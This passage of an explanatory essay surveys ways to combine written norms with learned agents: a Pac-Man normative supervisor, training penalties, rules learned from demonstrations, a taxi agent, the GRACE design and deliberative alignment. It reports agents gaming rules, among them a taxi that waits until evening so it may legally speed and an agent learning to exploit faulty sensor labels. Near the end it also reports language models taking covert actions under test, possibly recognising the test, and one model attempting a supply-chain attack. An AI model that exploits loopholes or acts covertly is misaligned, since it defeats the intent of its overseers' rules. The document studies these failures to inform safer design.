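Size makes the comparison harder, because a large rulebook can fail as badly as a network to meet Guarini's demand that a standard be surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for a person to reason with. Most people could read the 29 RoboCup rules in a few minutes, but OpenTaxSolver has about 16,000 lines, and reading them once at ten seconds a line would take more than 44 hours. Reading each line separately would still not show how the rules interact, and exceptions and priorities depend on those interactions. A rulebook with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs in which one rule might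 override or contradict the other.

Traces reduce this burden, because a reader checking one decision needs only the rules that contributed to it. They are less useful for predicting how the program will treat everyone else. To check that, a programmer can test one condition at a time, as Steging and colleagues do with networks, and then trace any fault to a particular rule.

The trace also does not explain the facts themselves. If a language model supplied the fact `good_faith`, the trace will show only that it is true, and anyone who wants to know why will have to examine the model.

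## Can written rules and learned models be combined?

A hybrid system joins a learned model to explicit rules. For example, a language model can classify an act as done in good faith, and Prolog can then derive the consequences. Normative-CILP was also a hybrid, with the rules built into a network's starting weights. Engineers can instead keep the rules outside the learned model and use them to block its actions, penalize it during training, or provide text for it to learn from. The choice affects what anyone can guarantee about the system's behavior and how much damage a wrong fact does.

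### Blocking a trained agent's actions

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent to play and then imposed a norm on it: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. They wrote the norm as a logical rule and put a program, the normative supervisor, between the agent and the game. Before each move, the system goes through five steps:

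1. The game gives the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves.
2. A translator turns this information into logical facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)".
3. The translator adds rules about what counts as eating a ghost. Moving north counts if a scared ghost is on or next to the square to the north, because the ghost might move there too.
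4. A theorem prover works out which moves the rules prohibit.
5. The agent chooses the remaining move with the highest expected score.

Logicians call the rules in step 3 constitutive norms. They are necessary because "do not eat ghosts" doesn't mention north or south, so somebody who knows the game has to connect the rule to those moves.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested the supervisor in batches of 1,000 games. An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 1.74 per game without the supervisor and 0.04 with it. It won about 91 per cent of games either way, but its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mostly because it no longer earned points for ghosts. The programmers could also change the norms without retraining the agent.

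They prove that if the rules permit at least one move, the supervisor lets through only permitted moves. But it checks only one move ahead, so Pac-Man can end up in a corridor between two scared ghosts, where every move, including standing still, may count as eating a ghost. In that case the supervisor scores each move to find the least bad ones. It treats the move as obligatory, counts the rules that apply, and subtracts the number of rules that this assumption defeats. The agent can choose any of the moves with the highest score.

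This procedure can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a position recorded from an earlier game, moving west or east broke two rules and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. However, the score counts all violations equally, regardless of their importance. A similar supervisor in a car might count hitting a pedestrian and crossing a solid line as one violation each.

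Keeping the rules separate from the learned policy also has a drawback, because the policy doesn't account for which moves the supervisor will block. When the rules forbade eating the power pellets, Pac-Man won only 13.9 per cent of games, although it could have won without eating them. Sometimes the policy kept ranking a blocked move first and standing still second, so Pac-Man stayed where it was and risked being eaten.

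Another version let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely once it had eaten one. The agent broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 under the simple ban. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra points taught the agent to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The difference could be due to chance, but a later experiment with a simulated taxi produced clearer evidence of an agent exploiting an exception.

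### Punishing violations during training

Rules can also influence what an agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the supervisor's verdicts to punish the agent during training. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained deep neural networks with penalties for breaking written norms. For each norm, a programmer describes the sequence of events that would violate it. A small program tracks events and reduces the agent's reward if that sequence occurs.

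In a smaller maze, the networks ate about 3.7 ghosts per game without norms and fewer than 0.01 with a penalty for eating ghosts. A harder test combined three norms: eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, never eat ghosts, and stand still for a turn after eating one. The first norm had priority over the second. Networks trained with the better of two methods missed the 100-point deadline in about 3 per cent of games and ate 1.1 ghosts per game, barely more than the one they had to eat. They almost always stood still afterwards. This is much better evidence than the RoboCup experiments that a network can learn to act on a contrary-to-duty obligation, although people still had to write the norm.

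The method doesn't guarantee compliance. According to AIhub, a website about AI research, such penalties have to be set by trial and error, the agent needs retraining whenever the norms change, and even the best policy may not minimise violations. Giving one norm absolute priority can also cause problems. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would never leave the garage if its top priority were to avoid collisions, because every journey carries some risk. They therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

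### Deriving the rules from demonstrations

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, had a program derive the rules from demonstrations. If the demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, the program treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It assumes all other actions are prohibited. The learner then practises the task using only the obligatory and permitted actions.

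They tested this in a simulated supermarket where the task was to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner's choice was narrowed to a single action on 278 of the 349 squares it could occupy, or 80 per cent. With so few choices left, it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable.

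This comparison leaves out the time it took to produce the demonstrations. They came from another reinforcement learner, which Scheutz and Little had trained for 2,500 episodes with penalties for breaking norms that programmers had written. The method therefore saves time only when suitable demonstrations already exist, for example from people.

Most of the 278 "obligations" are probably just efficient ways to reach the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner labels obligatory may simply be the best one. A second algorithm compared two complete shopping trips and inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Of these, only paying for what one takes is a norm in most shops, since shoppers don't have to buy anything.

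Scheutz and Little say their learner never violates a norm, but this depends on the demonstrators being faultless and every action having its expected result. In the basket task, the learner's only input was its own coordinates. If another shopper stood in its way, the rule for that square would still send it forward. If somebody pushed it onto a square that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no permitted action.

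### A taxi with several advisers

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a pipeline meant to cover everything from gathering norms to obeying them. In its analogy, the learning agent is Pinocchio, and a panel of advisers is Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. Each adviser represents an interested party and contributes arguments about when a norm applies.

One norm prohibits stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis should be exempt unless they are off duty. The police argue that the exemption should also lapse if there is parking nearby. A program combines these arguments to decide whether the norm is in force, and reports a violation if a taxi stops while it is.

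For each action, the agent learns to estimate how much reward and how many violations will follow. It discards any action with more expected violations than necessary, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward. Suppose it could stop at once for a customer (worth 100 points, but illegal), drive on to a parking space at 70 km/h (80 points, also illegal), or drive there legally at 50 or 30 km/h (60 or 40 points). It would drive there at 50 km/h, the legal option worth the most points. Unlike the Pac-Man supervisor, this agent can avoid a legal move that would make a violation unavoidable later, because its estimates include later violations.

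In a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating any norms. Alcaraz wrote the norms and arguments for this test by hand. A separate algorithm for finding exceptions in behavioural data was tested only on other datasets, so the experiments don't show how well the taxi would do with norms gathered by the pipeline.

### Norm avoidance

In another version of the town, there was no penalty for waiting before the taxi picked up a passenger. The rules let the taxi exceed the speed limit if it was running late with a passenger. The agent learned to wait until evening, when any trip counted as late, and then drive fast without breaking any rule.

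Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm so that it can do what the norm would otherwise prohibit. For example, some people reportedly adopted dogs during the Covid lockdowns because dog owners could go out for walks. Similarly, a tram that may speed only when it is late could make itself late by waiting at a stop to collect more passengers, and then speed to the next one.

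A programmer could write tighter exceptions, but Alcaraz doubts that anyone would foresee every loophole. Banning people from adopting dogs just to go for a walk would also be unfair to real dog lovers. Artificial agents have no such rights, so designers can hold them to the spirit of a norm as well as its letter.

Under Alcaraz's proposal, an agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The tram is responsible for its lateness, so its training counts the speeding against it. Under this test alone, a tram that waited for someone in a wheelchair would also be responsible for being late. The most refined version excuses the agent if the exception arose while it was properly pursuing another approved goal, but the designer has to list those goals in advance.

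Alcaraz tried three versions on six small decision problems. An agent that simply maximised reward behaved correctly in one, and the three versions did so in four, five and all six. The problems used the same distinctions as the definition of norm avoidance, so the results mainly confirm that the methods implement that definition. The problems were also fully predictable, whereas the effects of a real tram's actions on its timetable can't be predicted exactly.

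### Keeping reasons in a separate module

A penalty during training mixes two questions, what would work and what is permissible, in one set of weights. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that this prevents people from inspecting or contesting the agent's answer to either question. Their design, GRACE, divides the work among three modules:

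- The Moral Module uses formal logic to work out which kinds of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the AI agent, which can be of almost any type, and picks the most effective action of a permissible kind.
- The Guard checks that action and stops it if it is impermissible.

The Pac-Man supervisor needs a complete set of rules in advance, whereas GRACE can acquire its rules gradually from a Moral Advisor, who might be a user, an expert or a committee. The advisor tells the agent that its action in a particular case was wrong, what it should have done instead, and why. For example, the advisor might tell a therapy assistant that it should have assessed a patient's risk of self-harm because she had mentioned hurting herself. The Moral Module can then apply the same reason to similar cases.

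The rules refer to kinds of action, such as "assess the risk of self-harm", but the assistant's basic action is to produce the next few words. Something has to decide whether asking a patient how she has been sleeping counts as assessing the risk. In Pac-Man, a programmer could write down what counts as eating a ghost because there were only five moves. Nobody could list every sentence that counts as assessing a risk, so the Guard would probably need a learned classifier. Similarly, the Moral Module can't apply the rule unless something first recognises that the patient is at risk.

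Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with the therapy assistant and mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model. They leave empirical evaluation to future work, so their case for GRACE is mainly an argument about good design.

### Training a specification into a language model

Developers can also teach a language model the rules as text. *Deliberative Alignment* (Melody Guan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes this method. OpenAI writes a specification of how its models should handle risky requests. A model receives a request along with the relevant part of the specification, then writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A second model grades the results against the specification. The good examples become training data with the specification removed from the prompt, so the trained model learns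 to use the rules without being shown them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The grading model again has the specification, but it receives only the answers, not the reasoning, to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI reported that this training made its o1 models harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used the method to train models on a short specification that prohibited covert actions. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a written constitution, but Claude Mythos 5 still attempted the supply-chain attack during AISI's tests.

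A company can publish the specification for others to read and criticise, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. The same network interprets the request, recalls the relevant rule and decides whether that rule applies, so a tester can't easily check any of these steps separately.

### A correct rule with a wrong fact

Suppose everyone agrees on the taxi's parking rule, which lets taxis stop on the road unless there is parking nearby. A taxi pulls up beside a car park with free spaces, but glare from the sun causes its camera software to report that the car park is full. The system reasons validly from this report and the rule that the taxi may stop on the road, but the stop is illegal. The system's log records no violation because it is based on the same false report.

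The consequences depend on where the rules are.

| Use of the rules | Effect of the false report |
|---|---|
| Blocking actions | The supervisor allows an illegal stop. Repairing the camera software corrects later decisions. |
| Punishing violations in training | The agent escapes the penalty and may learn to stop there. It needs retraining after the repair. |
| Deriving rules from demonstrations | A driver who correctly used the car park seems to have entered a full one. The learner may conclude that it must do the same. |
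| Separate moral module | The module permits the stop. The Guard agrees if it uses the same camera. |
| Specification trained into a language model | The model may recall the right rule and apply it to the wrong situation. |

An agent can also learn to exploit an error in training. Suppose stopping on the road saves time worth 3 points and the penalty for a violation is 10. With correct facts, an illegal stop loses 7 points. If the software misses the free spaces 80 per cent of the time in glare, the average penalty falls to 2 points and stopping gains 1. An agent that can detect glare will learn to stop illegally when there is glare. Alcaraz's taxi would be harder to mislead because it puts avoiding any expected violation ahead of reward, but it would also learn to stop if the software always missed the spaces.

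The Pac-Man supervisor had a simpler problem of this kind. In one test, the norm prohibited eating the blue ghost but allowed eating the others. Pac-Man and the blue ghost could reach a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move looked harmless, but the pellet then scared the ghost in time for Pac-Man to eat it. Neufeld and colleagues found the cause and added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from such places.

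### Testing the interface separately

In the Pac-Man, supermarket and taxi experiments, the simulation supplied the facts that the rules needed. A real taxi would need a trained classifier to recognise a free parking space, and this classifier could learn the wrong conditions, just as Bench-Capon's networks did. Critics can therefore object that a hybrid only moves the learning problem to the step that turns perception into facts for the rules.

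Neufeld and colleagues assume that labels are correct, and accept that this would be a strong assumption in many real settings. Wrong labels would lead to missed or unwarranted punishments, which could slow training and produce worse policies. But they argue that engineers can treat recognising the facts and complying with the norms as separate problems. They also trained networks on images of the game, while the game still supplied the correct facts used to apply penalties. One norm allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, although scared ghosts are so pale that their colours are hard to tell apart. Under this norm, the networks trained on images committed about 0.10 violations per game, compared with 0.05 for networks that received the positions and other facts directly.

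Separating the classifier from the rules makes testing easier. Anyone can tell from a photograph whether a car park has free spaces, without knowing traffic law. Testers can include photographs taken in glare, snow and darkness, and fixing the classifier improves how every rule that uses its output is applied. A single network that maps camera images straight to driving decisions would instead need condition-by-condition tests like those of Steging and colleagues.

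High accuracy on each label may not be enough. If a rule depends on five facts, and the system independently gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it gets all five right only about 90 per cent of the time. Testing on ordinary photographs also underestimates how often the labels will be wrong for an agent that has learned to seek out glare, so engineers need to recheck the labels in the situations that the trained agent actually enters.

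Separate testing works less well for labels such as "good faith" or "at risk of self-harm". Experts may disagree about these even when they have all the evidence, and whoever chooses the correct answers for the test has to decide part of what the norm means.
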